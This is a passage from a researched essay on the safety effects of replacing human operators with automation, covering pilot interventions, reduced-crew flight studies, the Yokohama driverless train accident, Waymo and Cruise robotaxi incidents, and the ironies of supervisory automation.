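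The audits also found that crews landed from 97% of unstable approaches, such as those flown too fast, although airlines generally want crews to break these off. Most of these landings stayed within all limits, but about one in ten exceeded a limit, for example by touching down slightly long. Of the few crews that did break off, 98% exceeded a limit while doing so. A safe landing from an unstable approach may reflect skill or a habit that will one day cause an accident, and the audit figures do not distinguish between the two.

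### NASA's search for successes

Holbrook and colleagues interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights to find out whether researchers could collect data on what people do well. They asked each pilot to describe something unexpected that had happened in routine work. Some of the answers seem to describe duties that pilots get no credit for. Pilots notice when the controls feel different, much as the driver at Lamington noticed a dip. After hitting a bird, they report it on the shared radio frequency, which takes effort and helps only the aircraft behind them.

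The team also questioned 12 control-tower staff with an average of 33 years' experience. Ten estimated that they showed "resilient performance", NASA's term for adjusting to events so that operations can continue, at least once in every session at their position. Nine said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that no policy or procedure explicitly specified. These numbers are weak measurements because the controllers had just heard a presentation about resilience and the interviewers asked for examples of it, so their answers could not be used to estimate how often an adjustment made things worse. The controllers explained that their successes rarely reach a database because they saw adapting to routine disturbances as what they were paid to do, and so had little reason to report it.

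The researchers then looked for traces of such behaviour in flight recorder data. They used 1,000 flights, half of which had been too fast at 1,000 feet on the approach, to build a machine-learning model that recognised the conditions leading up to the excess speed. They then searched the flights that had stayed within the limit for moments when the predicted risk rose and then fell. On one flight it fell sharply after the selected speed was lowered, and on another it fell after the pilot slowed the descent.

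This method could in principle count corrections across millions of flights, which nobody can do with interviews. So far it has produced two worked examples and no overall rate. Flight recorders also don't show what the pilot intended, and flying too fast at 1,000 feet doesn't mean that a crash was close. In a second analysis of 980 departures from Barcelona, pilots made almost half of their control surface checks at a single turn on the way to the runway. They probably choose the moment deliberately, but that isn't evidence that the choice prevents harm.

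*Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, 2019) uses a thought experiment to compare how often human error contributes to accidents with how often pilots manage malfunctions safely. Jets worldwide had 388 accidents in 244 million departures between 2007 and 2016. If human error played a part in 80% of the accidents, it contributed to about 310. If pilots managed a malfunction without an accident on 20% of the flights, they did so about 48.8 million times.

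Dividing the second number by the first gives about 157,000. So if more than one in 157,000 of those malfunctions would have become an accident without the pilots, then pilots prevented more accidents by handling malfunctions than human error contributed to. The actual proportion seems likely to be higher than that, but nobody has measured it.

The inputs are also rough. The 80% is the top of a 70% to 80% range from a 2001 study of civil and military flying, which Holbrook applies to commercial jets. The working group had reported malfunctions as a threat on 20% of normal flights, and Holbrook counts pilots as intervening on all of those flights. His calculation leaves out everything pilots do about weather or other people's mistakes, which understates their contribution. On the other hand, an automated aircraft might have handled many of these malfunctions. Holbrook used the numbers to show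 how much the accident record leaves out, and they do not need to be exact for that purpose.

### What the human-error share means

Arguments for removing operators often start from that 80%. Holbrook and colleagues cite Uber, which was planning a network of air taxis in 2016. Uber named pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded that companies would want full autonomy as quickly as possible.

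An accident counts towards the share if human error was one of its causes, and most accidents have several causes. The working group found manual handling errors in over 60% of the accident reports it reviewed. These errors tended to occur alongside inadequate training, automation whose behaviour the pilots could not see, and difficulty taking over from automatic control. Removing the pilot would have prevented the handling errors, but it would also have left nobody to take over from the automation.

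The share of accidents attributed to human error also depends on how well everything else works. Suppose a fleet has 100 accidents in a decade, 50 from pilots' errors and 50 from mechanical faults. If engineers eliminate 40 of the mechanical accidents, the human share rises from 50% to 83%, although the pilots fly exactly as before. We would therefore expect a high human share in an industry with very reliable machines, whether its pilots are good or bad.

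The errors are still real. If the share is even roughly right, preventing people's mistakes would do more than anything else to reduce accidents further, and a machine that avoided those mistakes without adding its own would save many lives.

The working group credits three kinds of automatic protection with contributing significantly to lower accident rates: systems that prevent collisions between aircraft, systems that warn of terrain, and envelope protection, which keeps an aircraft within safe limits of flight. In 1998 a joint programme of American industry and government set out to cut the fatality rate of commercial flying by 80%, and by 2007 it reported a fall of 83%. That fall followed a plan of several safety measures, and the working group does not separate what each one contributed. It also warns that the protections introduce failures of their own, as the software on the 737 MAX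 later did.

These systems mostly worked alongside a crew. A terrain warning, for example, prevents a crash only if a pilot responds. In 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of birds over New York. The NTSB concluded that the captain's decision to ditch in the Hudson River gave the people on board the best chance of survival, and that the aircraft's automatic protection against a high angle of attack also helped. This kind of evidence supports giving pilots more automation, but it supports flying without pilots much less.

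### One pilot at the controls

Removing one of two pilots is a smaller step, and researchers can test it directly. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone for long stretches of the cruise while the other sleeps. Later, a single pilot might fly the whole route alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) currently requires two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet, apart from short breaks, and wants any change to be at least as safe.

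*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes a study that EASA commissioned from Dutch and German aerospace researchers. The team first set out what a two-pilot crew does in situations ranging from a radio call to a fire on board, then asked what would change if one pilot were asleep. They used published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment covered fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia (grogginess after waking), and the other covered normal flight and failures.

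Starting from the crew's work brought out several things the second pilot does besides flying:

- Checking decisions. In a simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to, and corrected it only after the other pilot had come back.
- Noticing that a colleague is unwell. A second pilot can see closing eyes, sweating or illogical actions, and can ask questions. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to detect subtle incapacitation.
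- Sharing the work. A complex failure could give the lone pilot a high workload, although this varied a good deal between crews.
- Being available at once. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, in which a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the situation and put on a mask.

Some of these duties are hard to automate. The researchers found no single instrument that measures every form of incapacitation. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they might come too late, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

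Some of the experimental results did not count against the proposal. In the fatigue experiment, the lone pilot's workload stayed comfortable, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, and the experiment had few participants. In addition, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo stretch, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

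Rutten and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety. The study did not estimate an accident rate, so it does not quantify any added danger. The researchers could not assess several systems meant to support the lone pilot because the manufacturers had not supplied details of them. Crews today do not always have two alert pilots either, because one may nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies.

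EASA has moved the target date for its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia (2025) in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. Meanwhile, it is concentrating on new cockpit technology for flights that keep both pilots, and says the technology must first be shown to be beneficial there. Transport unions oppose reduced-crew operations, and their international federation, the ITF, demands at least two pilots at every stage of every flight in its campaign *Safety Starts With 2*.

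Such questions are hard to settle without published data, as a US dispute over much smaller jets shows. In September 2026 the FAA withdrew a 40-year-old exemption that allowed one pilot to fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, affecting roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). Two industry groups asked to see the data behind the decision (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*). By late October the FAA's head supported exploring another route to single-pilot approval (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*). Finding out whether one pilot is more dangerous than two would require comparing accident rates on similar flights with one pilot and with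 two, because noncompliance alone would not show it.

### The human filter

Even a long and complete record can mislead a designer if people ran the system while the record was being compiled. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) collects mistakes of this kind from safety cases for autonomous systems. In one, the human filter pitfall, people avoid situations they know to be dangerous, so the record contains few of them. A component can then look proven although it has hardly ever met the conditions in which it fails.

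Koopman and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical automatic emergency brake that works poorly when an obstacle appears in a tight curve. Human drivers slow down for such curves, so the brake rarely has to deal with an obstacle there at speed, and its record shows few failures. A driverless car might take the curve as fast as its tyres allow, even though it cannot see round the bend. If its designers relied on the brake's record, they would expose the brake to the situation that human drivers had kept it out of.

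An invented example shows how large the effect could be. In it, the brake fails in 1 of 1,000 ordinary emergencies but in half of those on tight curves at speed. If 1 in 100,000 of human drivers' emergencies happens on a tight curve at speed, the overall failure rate is 0.001005, and a record of 10,000 emergencies will probably contain no such case. If 1 in 100 of the driverless car's emergencies does, the same brake's failure rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.006, about six times as high.

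The drivers in this example get no credit for the duty they perform by slowing down, and aviation has similar real cases. An airline told the PARC/CAST working group about a flight management system that mishandled a simple instruction to reach a certain height by a certain point. Pilots could enter the instruction and it might look right, but the guidance would be wrong. The audits showed that pilots regularly switched to more basic modes when the system could not easily do what controllers asked. A flight that ends normally after such a switch adds to the aircraft's good record, even though the pilot took the task away from the system.

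The pitfall also affects the choice of tests. Koopman and colleagues warn against testing an automated vehicle only in situations where human drivers often crash. It might handle all of those and still fail in ordinary situations that rarely appear in crash statistics because people manage them safely every day.

### The net effect of removing a person

Whether replacing a person with automation makes a system safer depends on three quantities. Let *C* be the number of accidents per year that the person causes and the automation would avoid, *P* the number that the person prevents and the automation would not, and *N* the number of new accidents that the automation would cause. The replacement changes the yearly number of accidents by *P* + *N* − *C*, so it makes the system safer if this is negative.

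Accident records give a rough upper limit for *C*. On Holbrook's figures, that limit is about 31 a year for the world's jets, and the true value is lower if the replacement would have made some of the same mistakes. The audits and interviews make it likely that *P* is above zero, but they don't show how large it is, because they record how often pilots act and not how often an accident would have followed if they hadn't. *N* is the hardest to estimate from existing records, because people have kept some situations from reaching the machines.

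So neither the 80% nor the 48.8 million is enough to settle the argument. In airline flying, at least, those who want to remove pilots still bear more of the burden of proof, because the present system with pilots already has a very low accident rate and *P* and *N* are unknown. For a system with a poor record, a large *C* might justify accepting more uncertainty about *P* and *N*.

Running the automated system for long enough would answer the question directly. For airliners, 95% confidence that the fatal accident rate is no worse than one in ten million flights would require about 30 million flights without a fatal accident, because (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ falls to 0.05 when *n* is about 3 × 10⁷. At the traffic levels in Holbrook's example, that is more than a year of flying by every commercial jet in the world. Road crashes are far more common, so the crash records of driverless taxis can provide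 at least part of an answer much sooner.

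## What was dropped when trains and taxis lost their drivers

Airliners still have two pilots, so researchers can only estimate the effect of removing one. Some railways and taxi fleets have already removed the driver, so researchers can check which of the driver's duties were taken over and which were dropped.

### The grades of automation

The international standard with the twelve basic functions of train operation, IEC 62267, also grades a railway by how many of them people still perform. Foreste and Viacava (2025), in *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, a study for the European Union's rail research programme, describe what the grades mean in practice:

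| Grade | Staff on the train | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Driver | The driver drives, and an automatic system guards against excess speed and missed signals. |
| GoA2 | Driver | The train runs and stops by itself. The driver starts it, watches the track and takes over if something fails. |
| GoA3 | Attendant | The train also departs by itself. The attendant may work the doors and takes over in an emergency. |
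| GoA4 | Nobody | Every function is automatic. |

The step from GoA2 to GoA3 is probably the largest for safety, because nobody watches the track ahead any more and the system has to prevent collisions with obstacles and people. At GoA4 the standard assigns eleven of the twelve functions to technical systems alone. Staff in a control centre may also perform the twelfth, detecting and managing emergencies.

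That twelfth function groups fire, smoke, derailment, passengers' calls and evacuation in a single row of the table, although these are the situations where a driver is most useful. The Office of Rail and Road's additions to the table include track defects, infrastructure failures, severe weather, and responding to how people behave when there are no staff on the train. A driver who sees somebody swaying at the platform edge can slow down and sound the horn before that person falls onto the track.

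### How unattended metros replace the driver

The regulator handles many of these duties by requiring changes to the railway that make them matter less. If a platform has barriers, the train must be unable to leave until every door and barrier has closed and nothing remains between them. If it has no barriers, sensors must check the whole gap between the train and the platform, as well as the track in front.

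Other duties relied on the operator's senses, which sensors now have to replace. A driver can feel a derailment, but an unattended train needs equipment to detect one, brake, and alert the controllers in time for them to stop other trains. In 2021 an earthquake derailed a driverless train in Tokyo. About ten minutes later a dispatcher switched the power back on to move the train to the next station by remote control, and sparks and smoke came from beneath it. A driver on board would probably have told the dispatcher that the train had derailed.

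The obstacle detection system needs a longer range at higher speeds, so that the train has room to brake. If the system stops the train, only an authorised person may let it continue, after recording the suspected cause and how it was resolved. Every carriage must have a two-way voice link between passengers and a controller, and the train must raise an alarm automatically if the link fails. The operating company also needs an evacuation plan at least as effective as having staff on board, which is hard to achieve when a train is stuck in a tunnel.

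The first driver of the morning also used to find out whether the line was clear. A 2022 draft from the Office of Rail and Road called for a train without passengers to sweep the whole line each day before unattended service began, unless the line ran round the clock. The final 2024 version calls for a sweep only after unattended running has stopped for more than 24 hours, or on a section that staff have closed for repair or upgrading. A metro that shuts for five hours each night does not need a daily sweep under this rule, although the companies running it must still be satisfied at all times that the line is safe.

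The sweep train may itself run unattended, slowly enough to stop before reaching anything its sensors detect. It would find a fallen branch, but would need another kind of sensor to find a dip like the one at Lamington. For such defects, the guidance suggests on-train detection or cameras at critical places but gives no method, so each railway has to work out how to replace what a driver feels.

### The train that left Yokohama backwards

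The Yokohama Seaside Line in Japan began running unattended trains in 1994. At 20:15 on 1 June 2019, a train due to leave the terminus at Shin-Sugita set off in the wrong direction, reached 25 km/h and hit the buffer stop about 25 metres away. Of the 25 passengers on board, 17 were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) traces the accident to one broken wire and four pieces of equipment that did not reveal it:

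1. The wire carried the command for the motors to run outbound. Vibration had worn away its insulation against a steel rail, and it broke less than an hour earlier, on the train's previous outbound trip. The train carried on normally, because its motor controllers kept the last direction in memory. A different wire brought it back inbound.
2. At the terminus, equipment in the station ordered the train to go outbound. The unit on board confirmed that it had set this direction, but it took the confirmation from the wires that select the driving cab and not from the wire to the motors.
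3. The motor controllers received no direction command, so they kept the old one, inbound. The command to apply power came by yet another wire and arrived as usual.
4. A detector for backward running compared the movement of the wheels with the direction command. It had no command to compare them with, so it did not apply the brakes.

A second protection, against overrunning the end of the track, came too late because the train reached that section only after hitting the buffers.

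The Japan Transport Safety Board would expect someone on a crewed train to notice the backward movement and make an emergency stop. A driver would probably have had enough time. The train went from rest to 25 km/h in 24.5 metres, an acceleration of just under 1 metre per second squared. If the brakes slow the train at the same rate, a driver who applies them *t* seconds after departure stops it after about *t*² metres, so braking within just under five seconds would have stopped it within the 24.5 metres. Brakes take a moment to build up, so the time available was slightly shorter, but a driver who expects to move forwards should not need five seconds to react to the train moving backwards.

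None of the twelve functions explicitly covers going the right way, perhaps because it is hard to imagine a driver failing to notice. The equipment was also based on assumptions from trains with drivers. The backward-running detector followed a general specification for ordinary trains, which use it to catch a train rolling back slowly as it starts uphill. The motor controllers' memory came from ordinary trains too, but those generally send a power command only when a direction command is present. The controller design and the circuit design had each worked well until the manufacturer combined them. The circuit was based on the line's older trains, whose controllers had no such memory.

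The railway company, the train manufacturer and the equipment makers held 63 design meetings without examining this combination. The company believed the manufacturer was responsible for the design of the whole train, while the manufacturer believed it was fitting together devices whose makers were responsible for their safety. An early design took the confirmation from the wires that carry commands to the motors, but the designers changed it because the signal on those wires is different when a train backs up slightly after overshooting its stopping point.

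The Yokohama case is good evidence that a duty can disappear because nobody specified it. It does little to show that a machine cannot perform the duty, since Japan's six other operators of unattended lines all compared several sources of information about direction and kept the train still if they disagreed. The Yokohama line resumed service with drivers on board and about 60% of its usual trains, according to Japan Today's *Driverless trains back on track in Yokohama with drivers*.

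The company described the accident as its first in 25 years of unattended running, since the line opened in 1989. Other lines have had accidents, and in 1993 a malfunctioning automatic train in Osaka injured more than 200 people. These cases alone can't show whether unattended trains are more dangerous, because that requires knowing how far they ran and how often comparable trains with drivers had accidents over the same distance. Still, unattended metros now run in dozens of cities, and if removing the driver made them much more dangerous, it would probably be obvious by now. Their record mostly supports building railways that need little from a driver, with closed tracks and platform barriers, and is weaker evidence that a driver can be safely removed from a railway built around one.

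### Why main lines are harder

Engineers usually show that a new railway system is safe by following an accepted code of practice, comparing it with a similar system already in service, or estimating the risk from scratch. Foreste and Viacava found the first two methods of little help for driverless main-line trains, because the codes generally assume a driver and no existing system was similar enough. They drew ideas from safety work on unattended metros but judged metros too different to serve as a reference. A main line has level crossings, long stretches of open track, and trains of many kinds.

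They therefore had to estimate most of the risks directly, starting from a limit of one failure in a billion hours for any function whose failure could kill many people. They relaxed the limit where an independent safeguard would catch the failure. One safeguard they list applies the brakes if a train moves in either direction while its direction controller is in neutral. A similar safeguard might have stopped the Yokohama train, because it brakes a moving train that has no direction set.

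The analysis also found an integrity problem much like the one in converted cars. The designers wanted the module that drives the train to need only "basic integrity", the lowest and cheapest level, partly so that it would also suit GoA2 trains, which have a driver in the cab. Foreste and Viacava could not conclude that basic integrity was enough without a driver, and asked for design changes.

Their method could not have found every missing duty. They asked what would happen if each function in the specification failed, but a duty that nobody specified has no function that can fail. They acknowledge this and say the programme also needs an analysis that starts from how the railway operates. Some of the work closest to a driver's unwritten duties was still open in December 2025, including evacuation, communication with passengers, driving rules and the response to dangerous situations. An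 earlier project had identified some of the safety gaps, but its analysts had little contact with the designers beyond handing over their list, and several gaps remained in the next version of the specification.

### After a collision

Driverless taxis run on streets that nobody can fence off. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved off with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

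The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it pulled the car over towards the kerb. Engineers from the consultancy Exponent, whom Cruise's lawyers hired to investigate, judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and found out more before driving on. Clearing the lane after a minor crash is a sensible safety function, but Cruise's software did not first find out where the injured person was, a step drivers would hardly think of as a separate duty. Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars.

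A driverless Waymo taxi hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. She had run into the road from between stopped cars at drop-off time and suffered minor injuries. This time somebody checked before the car moved. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision near elementary school*, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

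The duty in question at Santa Monica was to slow down before a child appeared. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, recorded other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo's car was travelling at 17 mph when it braked. Waymo argued that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, whereas its car had slowed to less than 6 mph. That comparison concerns how quickly the driver reacts once the child appears. A careful driver who sees a school, a queue of parents' cars and a crossing guard may already have slowed to 10 mph, although many would not have.

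### School buses

Every American state requires drivers going in either direction on a two-lane road to stop for a school bus that is loading children. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to remain stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month, based on a single media report.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the problem to a software release from August. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way. The car then drove on to clear the path. Police issued 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, and nobody was hurt. Waymo updated every affected car by 17 November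 and in December filed a recall covering 3,067 of them.

Waymo had specified that its cars must stop for school buses, and they did stop. The gap was in how that duty ranked against getting out of the bus's way. Drivers know that the bus's lights mean a child may be about to cross, so it would not occur to them to hurry out of its way. A software release that did not appear to concern school buses upset that ranking across the whole fleet within weeks.

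The update did not end the problem. Education Week (2026) reports that on 19 December a Waymo car in Austin drove through the opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary facts about another case in Austin, on 12 January. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then queried a remote agent in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

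Five human drivers passed the same bus during the same stop. Education Week cites a survey-based estimate from school transport officials that drivers across the country pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so that is roughly once every 76,000 miles. There is no comparable figure for Waymo, so no one can say which is worse. Waymo's 12 citations include only the cases that police or cameras caught and that Waymo linked to this fault.

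Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, concluded that the recall had not fully solved the problem. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB looked into another case, from 25 March. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the software update had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total is not public and that Waymo replied that it has received no citations since March.

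### Fires, dark signals, floods and roadworks

Emergency crews rely on drivers to see what is happening and get out of the way, which can mean following a firefighter's gestures, reversing out of a street or mounting the kerb. A driverless car may instead stop and block the crew if its software cannot interpret the scene. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded more than 50 cases that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work.

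A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 darkened traffic lights across much of the city. Drivers are supposed to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop and take turns. Waymo's software contained that rule, and its cars crossed thousands of dark junctions that day, but in some cases they first asked remote staff to confirm. So many cars asked at once that answers came late, and cars stood still in the road until Waymo suspended the service. Human drivers keep a junction moving by negotiating informally with each other, without waiting for a small remote team, and this duty had been dropped. The power cut was also a common cause failure, because it made cars need help at hundreds of junctions at the same time.

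Train drivers and taxi drivers both have a duty to stop for floodwater they can't safely cross. The driver at Haddiscoe saw water on the line and stopped. On faster roads, a Waymo car might slow down for a flooded lane that it could not safely cross and then drive into it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The software detected the water but responded to it wrongly. While engineers worked on a permanent remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. NHTSA records that every affected car had these changes by 20 April 2026.

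Waymo cars also drove past closed ramps into construction sites on freeways. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 taxis over this (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A human driver who found herself among parked diggers would realise she had missed a sign and slow down, but the software could let the car continue at speed. NHTSA notes that Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had a remedy.

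In both recalls, the company took over the driver's former duty of deciding when not to drive. That can work well when the company can foresee the danger, as with a storm, but it helps less with roadworks that began an hour earlier.

### The crash record

Each of these cases is alarming, but a list of failures doesn't show how often human drivers fail. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared the crashes of Waymo's cars with those of human drivers in the same cities and on the same types of road. Their study, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles that the cars drove without anyone at the wheel, up to the end of January 2025.

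Crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse were 85% less frequent (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). Among crashes between vehicles at junctions, those that injured anyone were 96% less frequent (87% to 99%), and those in which an airbag inflated were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent. None of the eleven types of crash was significantly more frequent.

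In the terms used for pilots, *P* + *N* − *C* appears to be clearly negative for these taxis. They avoid far more injury crashes than they add, even without everything that human drivers did to prevent crashes. Waymo employees did the analysis, but they took the crash data from reports that companies must file with the regulator, so outsiders can check much of it.

The result has limits. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, and Waymo had driven about half that distance, too little to settle the question of deaths. The data also end seven months before the software release that affected school buses. And crash figures don't capture failures in some of the duties in this section, such as when a taxi blocks a fire engine and somebody dies in the fire, or when a car endangers a child by passing a school bus but doesn't hit the child.

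### Who bears the risk

Koopman and Widen object to judging driverless cars by total injuries alone. A fleet can injure fewer people overall and still expose some group to more danger than before. They are particularly concerned about people who are already vulnerable on the road. Suppose driverless cars cut a city's road injuries from 1,000 a year to 200, while injuries to children at school buses rise from one to three. The total has fallen by 80%, but the children are three times as likely to be hurt, and they gain little from a taxi service they do not use. A study the size of Kusano and colleagues' would probably not detect the two extra injuries.

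The usual reply is that delay also harms people. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation argued that waiting for automated cars to become nearly perfect could lead to many deaths, because human drivers would keep killing people in the meantime. In the example, rejecting the fleet to protect two children would leave about 800 other people injured each year, some of them also children. Most safety improvements also shift some risk onto other people. Early airbags saved many adults but killed some children in the front seat, and regulators kept airbags but changed their design.

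The published figures support the reply, because pedestrians and cyclists, the groups Koopman and Widen would worry about most, were better off. But the figures cover only groups large enough to measure, and software errors repeat. The five people who drove past the bus in Austin made five separate mistakes, whereas a fault in Waymo's software is present in every car that runs it, so the same children may be exposed to it every morning. However, Waymo could change the software in its whole fleet in 12 days, and nobody can change human drivers' behaviour that quickly.

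The airbag example suggests that the choice is seldom between accepting a fleet as it is and banning it. A company can often remove a particular risk with little effect on the overall reduction in injuries, as Waymo did when it kept its cars off freeways and out of bad weather. Authorities in Texas similarly asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo refused when it announced its recall in December 2025 because it believed its software fixes were sufficient. Granting the request would have preserved nearly all of the reduction in injuries, and the children in Austin would not have had to rely on the fixes.

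## The supervisor who remains

Companies that worry about what automation will lose usually keep somebody to watch the machine. Waymo's remote staff do this for its taxis, and airline pilots do it for much of a flight. A person who only watches may be unable to perform some of the unwritten duties, because those duties came from doing the work. Such a loss is easy to overlook because the person is still there.

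### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic account of this problem. She was a psychologist writing mainly about process plants, where a computer runs the process and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection with little thought behind it.
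2. The operator also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.
3. Taking over requires skill at the controls, an understanding of the process, and knowledge of what the process is doing at that moment. People build up all three by running it.
4. Automation takes away that practice.
5. When the operator has to take over, something is probably wrong, so the task needs more skill than ordinary running did.

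The operator therefore has a job that only somebody already controlling the process could do well.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge thought that an expert who had only watched for a long time might perform like the beginner. Operators also need time to learn what the process is currently doing, which they don't have when they must respond quickly to an alarm. Those who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

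Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on something that hardly changes for more than about half an hour. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it. If a controller keeps opening a valve to make up for a leak, the level looks normal until the valve can open no further.

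Bainbridge adds in passing that people running a process by hand notice odd behaviour in the variables they use to control it, but may be no better than anyone else at noticing changes in the others. This matters for hidden duties because it means that noticing is partly a by-product of control. A train driver who brakes by hand at every station finds out when the rails are slippery, which someone supervising an automatic train may not notice if the train still stops.

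An operator who becomes a supervisor is most likely to keep performing duties that start from a signal the supervisor still receives and that leave time to think, such as calling the fire brigade or suspending a service before a storm. Duties that depend on the feel of the controls, or on a practised response within seconds, are more likely to disappear even if the same person stays on as supervisor.

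The loss may take years to show. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A company that tests supervision with its most experienced staff may therefore get better results than it will with their successors.

### Dividing the work by list

Some designers plan which tasks to leave to people. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), in 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts compared the strengths of people and machines, an approach later known as MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at"). A designer using this approach might give repeated calculations to a computer and leave unusual decisions to the operator.

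Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that this method cannot improve how people and machines work together, because it treats automation as a substitute for part of a job, whereas automation changes the job and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. For example, when a fuel depot automates the choice of tank, the supervisor now has to find out which tank the software has chosen and judge whether the choice makes sense without having worked through it himself.

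A list can also leave tasks out. Noticing a dip in the track is not one of the twelve functions of train operation, so even a designer who divides those functions carefully between staff and machine will not assign it to either.

Somebody still has to decide what the machine will do, and a list can reveal a task that nobody has taken on. The Yokohama railway might have benefited from a list that included checking the direction of travel. Dekker and Woods' criticism is a better reason to study the job that remains after the tasks are divided than to do without lists.

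### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and a safety driver sat at the wheel. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driver had to watch the road and the system, hold her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, take over in an emergency, and record unusual events on a tablet.

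Uber relied on the safety driver to cover a known kind of situation. It trained its safety drivers to look out for people crossing in the middle of a block, but its software made no allowance for them. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. It predicted an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

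By then, Uber had removed or limited several other protections:

- Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank commands from both. In simulations that assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.
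- When Uber's system detected an emergency that needed hard braking, it held off for one second in case of a false alarm. It did not alert the driver during that second.
- If its maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system slowed the car only gradually and sounded an alert. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact.
- Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee had sat beside the driver to record events. Uber gave the driver this task as well after it installed the tablet, which let it run more test cars.

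Each of these decisions made avoiding a crash more dependent on one person's attention. While the car was moving, the driver spent 34% of the time looking down towards where NTSB said she had put her phone. According to records, her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again one second before it. NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

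Uber had a camera pointing at the driver. Supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, but they still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in under a year. The rate of violations per check can't be calculated, because Uber kept records only of checks that found a violation.

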